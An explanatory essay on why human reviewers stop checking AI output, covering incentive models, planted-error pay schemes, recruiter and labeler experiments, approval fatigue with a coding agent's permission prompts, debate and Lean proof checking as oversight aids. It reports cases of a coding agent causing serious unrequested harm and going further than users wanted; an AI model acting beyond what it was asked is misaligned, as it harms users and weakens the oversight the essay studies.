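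Better AI may also make the remaining errors harder to find. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1% and the reviewer's estimate of her chance of spotting an error falls from 80% to 20%, the gain from catching an error must rise from $12.50 to $500 for checking to be worthwhile to her.

A reviewer and her employer can easily disagree about whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong, each missed error costs the company $1,000, and the reviewer would catch 80% of errors. Each check then saves the company $8 on average and costs the reviewer $1 in effort. If she gets $12.50 per catch, a check earns her only 10 cents on average, so it makes sense for her to skip it.

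Finding an error can also create work, so a reviewer might even prefer not to find one. In the model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who detects an AI error has to redo the task herself. If redoing it costs the labeler $5, the gain she needs from catching an error to make checking worthwhile rises from $12.50 to $17.50 at a 10% error rate.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) applies similar reasoning to deference. If effort didn't matter, a reviewer should overrule an AI whenever she is more likely to be right. But when solving the problem herself takes effort, she will accept the AI's answer even if it is somewhat less likely to be right. The accuracy gap she will accept equals the value she places on avoiding the effort, divided by what depends on the answer (the gain from being right plus the loss from being wrong). If avoiding the effort is worth $1 to her and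 $10 depends on the answer, the gap is 10 percentage points, so a reviewer who would be right 95% of the time accepts the answer of any AI that is right more than 85% of the time. Her deference to a less accurate AI can look like self-doubt, but she already knows she is more accurate, so telling her so would not change her decision.

### Why better AI may not mean fewer missed errors

Checking less as an AI improves can be perfectly sensible, but it can use up the whole improvement. Suppose every five minutes of checking cuts the chance of missing an error to 37% of what it was, and every error that gets through takes 500 minutes to put right. A worker who wants to keep the total time as low as possible would then behave like this:

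| AI's error rate | Time spent checking | Share of errors missed | Outputs that still contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5 minutes | 10% | 1% |
| 4% | 6.9 minutes | 25% | 1% |
| 1% | none | 100% | 1% |

The AI has become ten times as reliable, but customers receive as many errors as before. The only benefit is the time reviewers save by checking less. Customers start to receive fewer errors only when the AI's error rate falls below 1%, by which point reviewers have stopped checking altogether.

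That worker knows the AI's true error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes one who trusts the AI too much, thinking it errs a tenth as often as it does. With the numbers above, she would think a 10% error rate was 1% and stop checking. She would save about 12 minutes per task but lose 45 to the additional errors, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A manager timing her work would see only the 12 minutes saved, and might present her as an example to her colleagues.

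### What it costs to pay for attention

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described the payment problem in a 2025 paper, *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*. In the paper, a company cannot see how hard its workers check, so it has to pay for results. The pay needed to keep a worker checking is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, so if errors become ten times rarer, the pay has to be about ten times higher. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational company may respond by delaying better AI, removing the human and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

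Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability *p*. The worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which costs her *c*(*e*), and catches an AI error with probability *q*(*e*). The final output is right with probability

1 − *p* + *p* × *q*(*e*).

If the AI's error rate is *p*, a worker who checks nothing still gets 1 − *p* of her outputs right. When the AI errs 1% of the time, checking everything thoroughly raises her accuracy only from 99% to 100%, so the company has to make that one percentage point matter a great deal to her if it wants her to check.

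In the simplest version, the chance of catching an error equals the effort, and the effort costs *e*²/2. If the company pays an amount *R* for every right output, the worker chooses *e* to maximize

*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2,

which gives *e* = *Rp*. To get an effort of 0.8, the company must pay 8 per right output when the AI errs 10% of the time and 80 when it errs 1% of the time. The effort itself costs the worker only 0.32 in both cases. Nearly all of the money rewards her for outputs that the AI would have got right anyway.

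Spot checks on a random sample of ordinary outputs don't solve this, because nearly all of those outputs are right too. Comparing workers with each other or paying a bonus for high overall accuracy doesn't solve it either. Yin and colleagues show that under any rule based only on which outputs turn out right, the necessary pay grows without limit as the AI's error rate, *p*, approaches zero. For complicated rules, though, they prove only that pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*, if the worker doesn't mind risk. That logarithm only doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, so the proof doesn't rule out rules that cost much less than a flat payment per right output.

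Their way out is to plant errors and pay for catching those. If a share *ρ* of outputs contains a planted error and the worker earns a bonus *b* for each one she catches, her effort in the simple version is *e* = *ρb*. The AI's own error rate has dropped out. With errors planted in 5% of outputs, a bonus of 16 produces an effort of 0.8 and costs the company 0.64 per output on average, compared with the 8 or 80 above. (The company also has to make the planted errors, which costs something.)

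The worker's belief in herself still matters, however. Yin and colleagues assume that she knows how her effort affects the number of errors she catches. If she thinks the same effort catches only a quarter as many errors as it really does, her effort falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the company would have to quadruple the bonus to make up for her doubt. The scheme also fails if she can recognise planted errors without checking. Reusing the AI's past mistakes is one way to prevent that. Yin and colleagues tested their method on existing survey and protein data with simulated labelers that behaved as the model assumes, so it still needs a trial with people.

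These results assume that people check only for money and that the company cannot fine anyone. Professionals who fear blame have another reason to check. Labelers fit the assumptions better, but some of them also care about doing the job well.

The paradox also weakens if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong, and all the errors fall in a recognizable tenth of the cases, such as tables with unusual accounting rules. The error rate in those cases is then 10%. In the first model, a gain of $12.50, instead of $125, would be enough for a confident reviewer to check them, and the reviewer could safely approve the rest without checking. Bastani and Cachon therefore favor AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to step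 in as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing the AI's output.

Authority may also motivate people. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes theoretical work by the economist Susan Athey, in which a company may want to leave a decision to a person even though the AI would decide better, because people in charge gather information more carefully. In some cases, a better AI makes the company worse off. By the same reasoning, a reviewer whose supervisor routinely reverses their rejections has less reason to check carefully.

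### Recruiters who knew how good their AI was

Some experiments suggest that people ease off when an AI looks reliable. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The same people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. So people can put in less effort and still trust the AI too little. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, showing them the AI's predictions added almost nothing.

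In the best-known experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each. They had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, and the data came from an international test of adult skills, so the right answers were not obvious from the résumés (Collins, *Human-AI collaboration*, 2024).

Some recruiters worked without AI, and the others got a "perfect" AI (about 99% accurate), a "good" one (about 85%) or a "bad" one (about 75%). Those with an AI knew which one they had. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, recruiters with the bad AI outperformed those with the good one. The recruiters with the bad AI spent longer on each application, were less likely to pick the AI's candidate automatically, and learned where the AI was weak.

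This is stronger evidence than a survey, because Dell'Acqua assigned the AIs at random and measured what professionals did. The direction of the result fits the first model. But the error rates did not differ greatly, at 25% for the bad AI and 15% for the good one. If a reviewer thinks she would spot 80% of errors and each check costs $1, checking is worthwhile when catching an error is worth at least $5 with the bad AI, or $8.33 with the good one. That difference can change the behavior of people who were already close to undecided about checking, but probably not of everyone. The labels may also have had an effect of their own, by prompting professionals who were told their tool was poor to prove themselves.

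The comparison between the two groups doesn't show how well the good AI would have done alone. If it would have beaten the recruiters in both groups, the result favors leaving more decisions to it, and the second group's vigilance was wasted effort. The recruiters also had advice while choosing candidates and had their own view of every résumé, whereas reviewers who approve finished output may form no view at all. An AI that errs in 15% of cases still gives reviewers many errors to catch, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the error rate is 1%.

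### When flagging an error makes more work

The emissions experiment in *Bias in the Loop* gave labelers a task very close to a real reviewing job. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned 2,784 workers to eight groups. Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. Half saw three wrong suggestions at the start, and half saw three right ones. Half could win a bonus for accuracy. The researchers scored everyone on the seven tables that followed.

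Workers who had to supply the right value flagged fewer suggestions. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as we would expect if finding an error creates work, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028), but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics.

In signal detection terms, workers seem to have raised their threshold for rejecting the AI's figure, with little sign that they got worse at telling right from wrong. Having to type in a value may even have made some of them look again and realize that the AI had been right. So the paper's abstract is a little too negative when it describes the requirement as reducing engagement. Whether the requirement does harm depends on how bad it is to miss an error compared with flagging a correct figure. Fewer flags at the same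 accuracy would be bad for a radiology department, where a missed bleed is much worse than an unnecessary second look, but a company that has to pay somebody to examine every flag might welcome them.

The bonus made no meaningful difference to any of the measures, but it was tiny, so the result doesn't show that labelers ignore incentives. The top 10% of workers each got £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task. A worker with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, or less than a penny per table. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too low or seemed out of reach. They also suggest that workers were already doing their best and that the difficulty of the tables held them back. Money and feedback together did help Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of money.

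Workers whose first three AI suggestions were wrong were also about as likely to accept the next one as workers whose first three were right. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did adjust to their AI's quality, but they had been told what it was. Three examples may be too few to change a labeler's opinion of the AI. Many workers may also not have noticed that the first three suggestions were wrong, and so had no reason to trust the AI less.

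Workers' existing attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who were more skeptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. In the first model, a skeptic believes *p* is higher, so more checks seem worthwhile to her.

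This does not show that companies should hire skeptics, because workers were not assigned their attitudes and skeptics may differ in other ways, such as being more careful. Suspicion was also unusually useful here because so many of the suggestions were wrong. If errors were rare, it would produce mostly false alarms. Beck and colleagues raise the more immediate worry that AI researchers may miss errors when they evaluate their own systems because they tend to like AI.

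The task covered only ten tables. Workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three and 48 on each of the others, perhaps because they were learning the task or losing interest. We would learn more from a labeler who had to work through 400 tables.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Anthropic estimates that developers using its coding agent, Claude Code, in manual mode have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At ten seconds each, 100 careful decisions would take about 17 minutes. Anthropic says people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls approval fatigue. This resembles the security fatigue NIST found in interviews, except that all the requests come from one program and most are harmless.

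Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users accepted 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier article. Approval rates alone can't show whether the agent improved or users became less careful.

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so they are capable of pushing back. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users scrutinize plans more. That is probably true, but the difference would be large even if they read both with equal care. A safe plan may still not be what the user had in mind, so there is much more to object to. Plans are also easier to judge, because they are in plain language and the user knows what she wants, whereas dangerous commands are rare and may be hard to recognise. In the model, plans have a higher *p*, a higher *d* and a larger *b*,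 the last because rejecting a bad plan can save hours of work.

Many developers have stopped making these decisions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. By Anthropic's count, 5% let any command through, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. This can be a sensible choice for someone working on a disposable copy of a project, but for others it makes rubber-stamping permanent.

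### Testers who approved dangerous commands

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

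The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have let through. If both had to approve every command, the catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely better than the classifier alone.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The incentive model offers one explanation, which is that a run of harmless prompts is evidence that the next one is harmless too. A tester who starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are could use Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance that the next prompt is dangerous after *n* harmless ones. That is 14% after five prompts and 2% after 50. At $1 per check and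 with an 80% chance of spotting the danger, the gain from catching a dangerous command that would justify checking rises from $8.75 to $65. On this view, she does worse because of what she has learned from experience, not because she is tired, and that experience is misleading because the vendor changed the rules.

The decline could have other causes. Habit is an obvious one, since pressing the same key 50 times makes it easy to press it again without considering whether checking is worth the effort. Each tester also faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the beginning.

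However, none of these explanations accounts for why testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before a long run of prompts could have worn them down. Approval fatigue within the session can explain at most the drop from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands they caught.

The testers may have approved the command because little was at stake. They had no code of their own to lose, a refusal might only have delayed the end of a paid session, and anyone who believed the study environment was harmless had no particular reason to read its warnings. Developers may be far more careful with a command that could wipe their company's database. Some testers may also have been unable to read the command, in which case more motivation wouldn't have helped. Others may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work. A follow-up could separate these explanations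 fairly easily by asking testers afterwards what the command would have done, which would show whether they had the ability to catch it, and by giving some of them a bonus that they would lose if the project suffered damage.

The results also don't include how often testers refused safe commands, so we can't calculate their sensitivity. If testers refused 3% of safe commands, like ordinary users, their *d*′ would be about 0.8, which is better than guessing but much worse than the 3.0 of the careful reviewer in the first section's example.

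Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It published them when announcing that auto mode would become the default, and it sells a product that customers can use more when it doesn't stop to ask. An outside vendor ran the sessions, which reduces this concern, but Anthropic chose the comparison, and planting clearly dangerous commands may particularly favor a classifier. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and admitted that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. The later study doesn't settle whether it is, because it compared the classifier with typical paid testers, hardly any of whom seem to have been reviewing carefully.

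Data from real use point the same way as the tester study. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The stakes were real, but users had chosen their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm. Because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, their agreement makes it more likely that manual approval lets a lot of harm through. Nobody asked the users or the testers how able they felt, so we don't know how much of this is due to self-doubt.

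### Labelers who pass their work to a language model

A labeler paid per item can also avoid the effort by giving the task to an AI. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts. From the workers' keystrokes and the style of their text, the researchers estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a follow-up with other colleagues, they estimated that around 30% of workers used one when given no instructions about using one. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

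Those estimates are three years old, and they concern writing summaries, which takes much longer than clicking "correct". The share among people who review AI labels today could be considerably higher or lower. These reviewers already have one model's label on the screen, and the company doesn't expect a second model to do the checking.

Pasting a table into a chatbot takes almost no effort, and a labeler who doubts her own ability may honestly believe the chatbot will check it better than she would. She could be right. If the first AI gets 2% of labels wrong and the chatbot independently catches 80% of those errors, only 0.4% of labels will still be wrong, which is better than many people would manage. But if both are the same model and make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 2%, and the company has paid for a human check that never happened. Planted errors may not reveal this, because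 a chatbot can catch a planted typo and earn the labeler her bonus while both models misapply the same accounting rule.

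## When the output really is beyond the reviewer's ability

A labeler who believes a chatbot would check a table better than she could may be right. If she is, encouraging her would do harm, because she would probably overrule more correct answers than wrong ones.

Experts can also be right to doubt their ability to check something. Lance Fortnow, who studies how much computing different problems require, writes in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he assumes a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise. But he gave up on fully understanding the original proofs of some famous theorems, even after hearing their authors explain them. For those, he trusts the authors and other people who he hopes have read the papers. Few readers are better qualified, so more self-efficacy probably wouldn't have helped him.

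A reviewer who doubts her ability to check an output is mistaken if she could find the errors with the time and tools her job gives her, even if she couldn't have produced the output herself. For example, a labeler who could never write a company's emissions report can still see that a figure comes from the wrong row.

Reviewers can be outmatched because they lack knowledge or time, or because experts disagree about the answer. An extra hour with an accounting table won't teach a labeler the rules needed to check it. Mathematicians had the knowledge but not the time when OpenAI released 712 papers on 6 October 2026. At 40 hours per paper, one referee would need about 14 working years to read them. A reviewer choosing between two research plans may have enough knowledge and time, but half of her colleagues may still disagree with her choice.

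### Raters without the subject knowledge

Some companies ask people to review outputs that they don't understand. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had told people who rated answers from Google's Gemini to stop skipping prompts that required specialist knowledge. Instead, they were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the background. Google replied that raters also give feedback on things like style and format. The notes are useful if somebody reads them, because they show which ratings are doubtful. The article doesn't show how accurate those ratings were.

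In the closest experiment, paid freelancers judged answers in fields they mostly didn't know. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people in the UK 48 questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first rated how likely each of two possible answers was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer.

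GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. The freelancers were right on 74% without the list and 73% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Each spent roughly 16 hours on research, but on average they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread. The list probably failed because its suggestions weren't very good. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

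Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, deferred because they rightly doubted their own ability to judge the answer, writing, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits existing beliefs, but some of the rise may have been justified. Suppose a reviewer is 75% sure an answer is right, and 20 minutes of research would turn up a contradiction in one out of five cases where the answer is wrong. If she finds none, she should now be about 79% sure, even if the answer is wrong, because she can't tell that it is. Participants also moved less towards wrong answers than towards right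 ones, so they learned something from the research, but not enough to improve their decisions.

The paper also casts doubt on a 2022 result by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, who found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and suggest that participants often answered what they knew and left the rest to the model. If someone is certain of 20 answers out of 100 and the model gets 75% of the others right, together they reach 80% without the person evaluating anything the model wrote. Once the model can answer those 20 as well, the person adds nothing. Consistent with this explanation, participants in the test of factual knowledge exchanged fewer messages with the model on questions they got right (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6 on those they got wrong). Harder questions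 may also take longer to discuss, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Questions on which experts disagree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree about which research is worth doing. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Each proposal was scored from 1 to 5 by four of them, first alone and then again after they had discussed their disagreements in pairs.

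Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals on the same topic was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If every comparison had a right answer and the researchers made their mistakes independently, 53% agreement would mean each researcher was right about 62% of the time (0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53). But there may be no right answer, in which case it makes little sense to ask how able a reviewer is.

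The final test set contains the 92 clearest comparisons, in which one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident after the discussion. Other researchers matched these labels an estimated 77% of the time, and the best AI model matched them 60% of the time. The 77% figure is a little rough because different people had often scored the two proposals in a comparison. For the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. These figures describe cases that somebody found easy, so a reviewer who has to judge every proposal that comes in should expect much more disagreement.

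Baig and colleagues report in their full paper that discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterward. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%, and there were only about 70 of those comparisons at each stage. An expert's confidence was somewhat informative in this setting, since agreement was low when experts were unsure.

The recorded discussions show why researchers disagreed:

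| Reason | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, e.g. about how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different views of what makes a proposal valuable | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

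Nearly a quarter of the disagreements came from misreading or confusing text, which more time might have fixed. A commenter on LessWrong's post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. Another 9% came from missing knowledge. But more than two fifths came from different expectations or values. An experiment could settle some of the differences in expectations, but more skill won't settle what counts as valuable. A reviewer who disagrees with a colleague for these reasons learns very little about her own ability, and her employer can't find out more by planting errors. It would make more sense to record both verdicts and why they differ.

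### Evidence without a verdict

When a question does have an answer, help can enable reviewers to check outputs they couldn't check alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of help on people judging whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. They recruited online workers screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The workers could say they were unable to assess a sentence, but the researchers asked them to avoid this and counted it as a wrong answer.

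The help came from an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each, picks out quotations, explains what they show and gives a verdict. On its own it judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average worker. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure (a confidence of 62% or less), a majority vote of workers was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

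In the main trial, separate groups of about 72 workers saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, workers were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw only the search results and quotations. No other kind of help made a reliable difference.

Workers who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts alongside the quoted evidence were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided workers on the ones it had misjudged. They relied on the assistant, so its mistakes cancelled out its benefits. Workers who saw only the quotations did better than unaided workers when the AI was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). The quotations behind a wrong verdict can still be useful, and people who have to draw their own conclusions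 from them may draw better ones.

Splitting a sentence into claims should help too, because a false date is easier to spot on its own than in a long sentence. We can't tell from this trial whether it does, because the list of claims always came with the AI's explanations. A list can also leave out the false claim, as Jain and colleagues warned their workers.

By a later round, the workers had become much better without help, scoring 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores now made them less accurate. The quotations had probably helped mainly by sparing workers the need to search well, a skill they then learned through practice.

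This also complicates the paper's best result. When the AI decides the sentences on which it has high confidence and workers shown quotations decide the rest, accuracy reaches 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for workers without help. But the unaided judgments came from an earlier round, when workers had less practice. In the later round, the same arrangement reached 90.3% when workers had no help.

Most of the remaining errors are in sentences that nobody reviews. The AI misjudges about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. Roughly 111 of those are among the 280 sentences that go to reviewers. With quotations, reviewers reduce those errors to about 43. The other 125 are in sentences the AI was sure about, which reviewers never see, so greater skill or confidence among reviewers can't reduce that number.

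### Critiques and debates

An AI can also criticize another AI's output, so the reviewer only has to judge whether its objections are right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in earlier studies such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code, but the critics sometimes invented problems.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and an AI critic objects to 16 of those and to 98 of the correct ones. The reviewer now has 114 outputs to check instead of 1,000, and 14% of them are wrong instead of 2%. If each check costs her $1 and she would spot 80% of errors, checking is worthwhile when catching an error saves at least about $9, down from $62.50. But she has to be able to recognize a bad objection. If she believes every objection, she will reject 98 correct outputs to catch 16 wrong ones, and she will be deferring to the critic instead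 of to the AI it reviews. OpenAI's code critic, CriticGPT, illustrates the difficulty. Jain and colleagues note that it did better than individual people, but that people working with it did not do better than the critic alone.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the reviewer decides who is right. Debate is meant to help because exposing a lie should be easier than defending one. A labeler may not notice that 869 is the figure for 2019, but she can easily check once one debater points to the row.

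*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the false statement half the time. Their accuracy did not detectably change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

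The rise from 41% to 57.6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who dropped their first answer and tossed a coin between the two options would have reached about 50%. The percentages imply that this group had around 92 people, too few to tell 57.6% from guessing. However, another group read debates before discussing them with each other, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%. Together, the two groups were right about 61% of the time, which guessing is unlikely to produce. So debates probably help people outside their field, but these people were still wrong about two times in five.

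People who were less confident before the debate gained about four percentage points more than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. Their confidence was a better guide than that of the programmers who missed silent defects in an agent's code, perhaps because the people in the debate study had just read the case against their answer. Discussing the debate with others did not help, but combining people's separate votes did. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to confident votes, groups were right 65.3% of the time.

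Earlier human trials of debate had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debates about COVID-19 claims improved people's judgment more than a single adviser did. People who read the debates were right 70.1% of the time. In DeepMind's trial, workers who saw one AI argument for each verdict did no better than workers without help. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who chatted with a language model were right 69% of the time, and people who also saw arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time. In the DeepMind and Recchia trials, each side argued only once and could not reply to the other, which may be why debate helped so little.

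Debate also looks better than it is when compared with an adviser that is wrong half the time, because nobody can do well by deferring to such an adviser. Most reviewers have an AI that is usually right, so a method has to beat accepting the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which a method had done this.

### Leaving the steps to a proof checker

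Mathematicians now have a more reliable way to review proofs they can't follow, which is to have a computer check each step of a version written in the language Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false, along with a Lean version, and Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Checking a proposed choice is easy, but finding one may take a very long time. The hypothesis held that for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest formulas with *n* variables.

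A reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to trace the steps, but she must still check that the theorem is stated correctly. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new method takes roughly 2^(*kn* log log *n* / √(log *n*)) steps, for some constant *k*. Dividing the exponent by *n* gives *k* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. It therefore eventually falls below any fixed *c*, and the hypothesis fails. Someone who knows the notation can check this in a minute, even if the proof would take her weeks.

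She also has to check the definitions, because Lean can verify a valid proof of the wrong theorem. For instance, if the definition of a step left out some of the work, the method would look faster than it is. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) considers this a more important worry than bugs in Lean. The Lean version can also differ from the written proof. In this case it proves a slightly weaker bound, so a reader who saw "verified" and quoted the paper's bound would be claiming more than Lean had checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. Their objection is to relying on the written argument, and it doesn't make the theorem in Lean false.

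The method makes up for a reviewer's lack of time but only partly for their lack of knowledge, since they must still understand the statement. It doesn't help with claims that nobody can state exactly in Lean, such as that a head scan shows no bleeding or that a research proposal is worth a year's work.

Fortnow wrote two days after the announcement that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. He had good grounds to defer, but other specialists kept working on the result. By then, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the best bound. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999, were going to study the proof with OpenAI. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation.

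An AI had outdone these researchers on a central question in their own field, and they responded by working on its proof. The Lean check may have made this easier, because nobody had to fear spending a week simplifying an argument that turned out to be wrong. They are among the people best able to read such a proof, so we can't infer much from their example about a labeler who can't follow the output at all, though she might be able to follow a simpler version once somebody has written it.

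## Interface designs that keep reviewers checking

A company can change a review screen much faster than it can change what its reviewers believe about themselves. Several screens that researchers have tested make people reject more AI outputs without always making them better at finding errors. Suppose an AI is right 90 times in 100, and a new screen makes reviewers so suspicious that they reject ten more outputs roughly at random. On average, they will catch one more error and reject nine more correct answers. The screen has lowered their threshold for rejecting an output without improving their ability to tell correct outputs from errors (their sensitivity). A trial that counted only caught errors would not show this.

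Most trials of these designs tested people who answered questions with AI advice. One tested doctors and medical students, but hardly any have tested people who review AI output all day.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An interface could show a labeler the emissions table without the AI's figure and reveal that figure only after she enters her own. If she types 533 and then sees that the AI suggests 869, she can keep her answer or change it. The design targets the maladaptive reward for skipping the check, which is the time she saves by approving the AI's figure unread. Because she has to enter a figure first, she can save that time only by typing a random one. Finding her own figure also gives her something to compare with the AI's.

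A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea, already familiar in healthcare, to AI advice. Online workers saw photos of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a harmless one.

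Some workers had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. The cognitive forcing groups either judged first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The results come from 199 people:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
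| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

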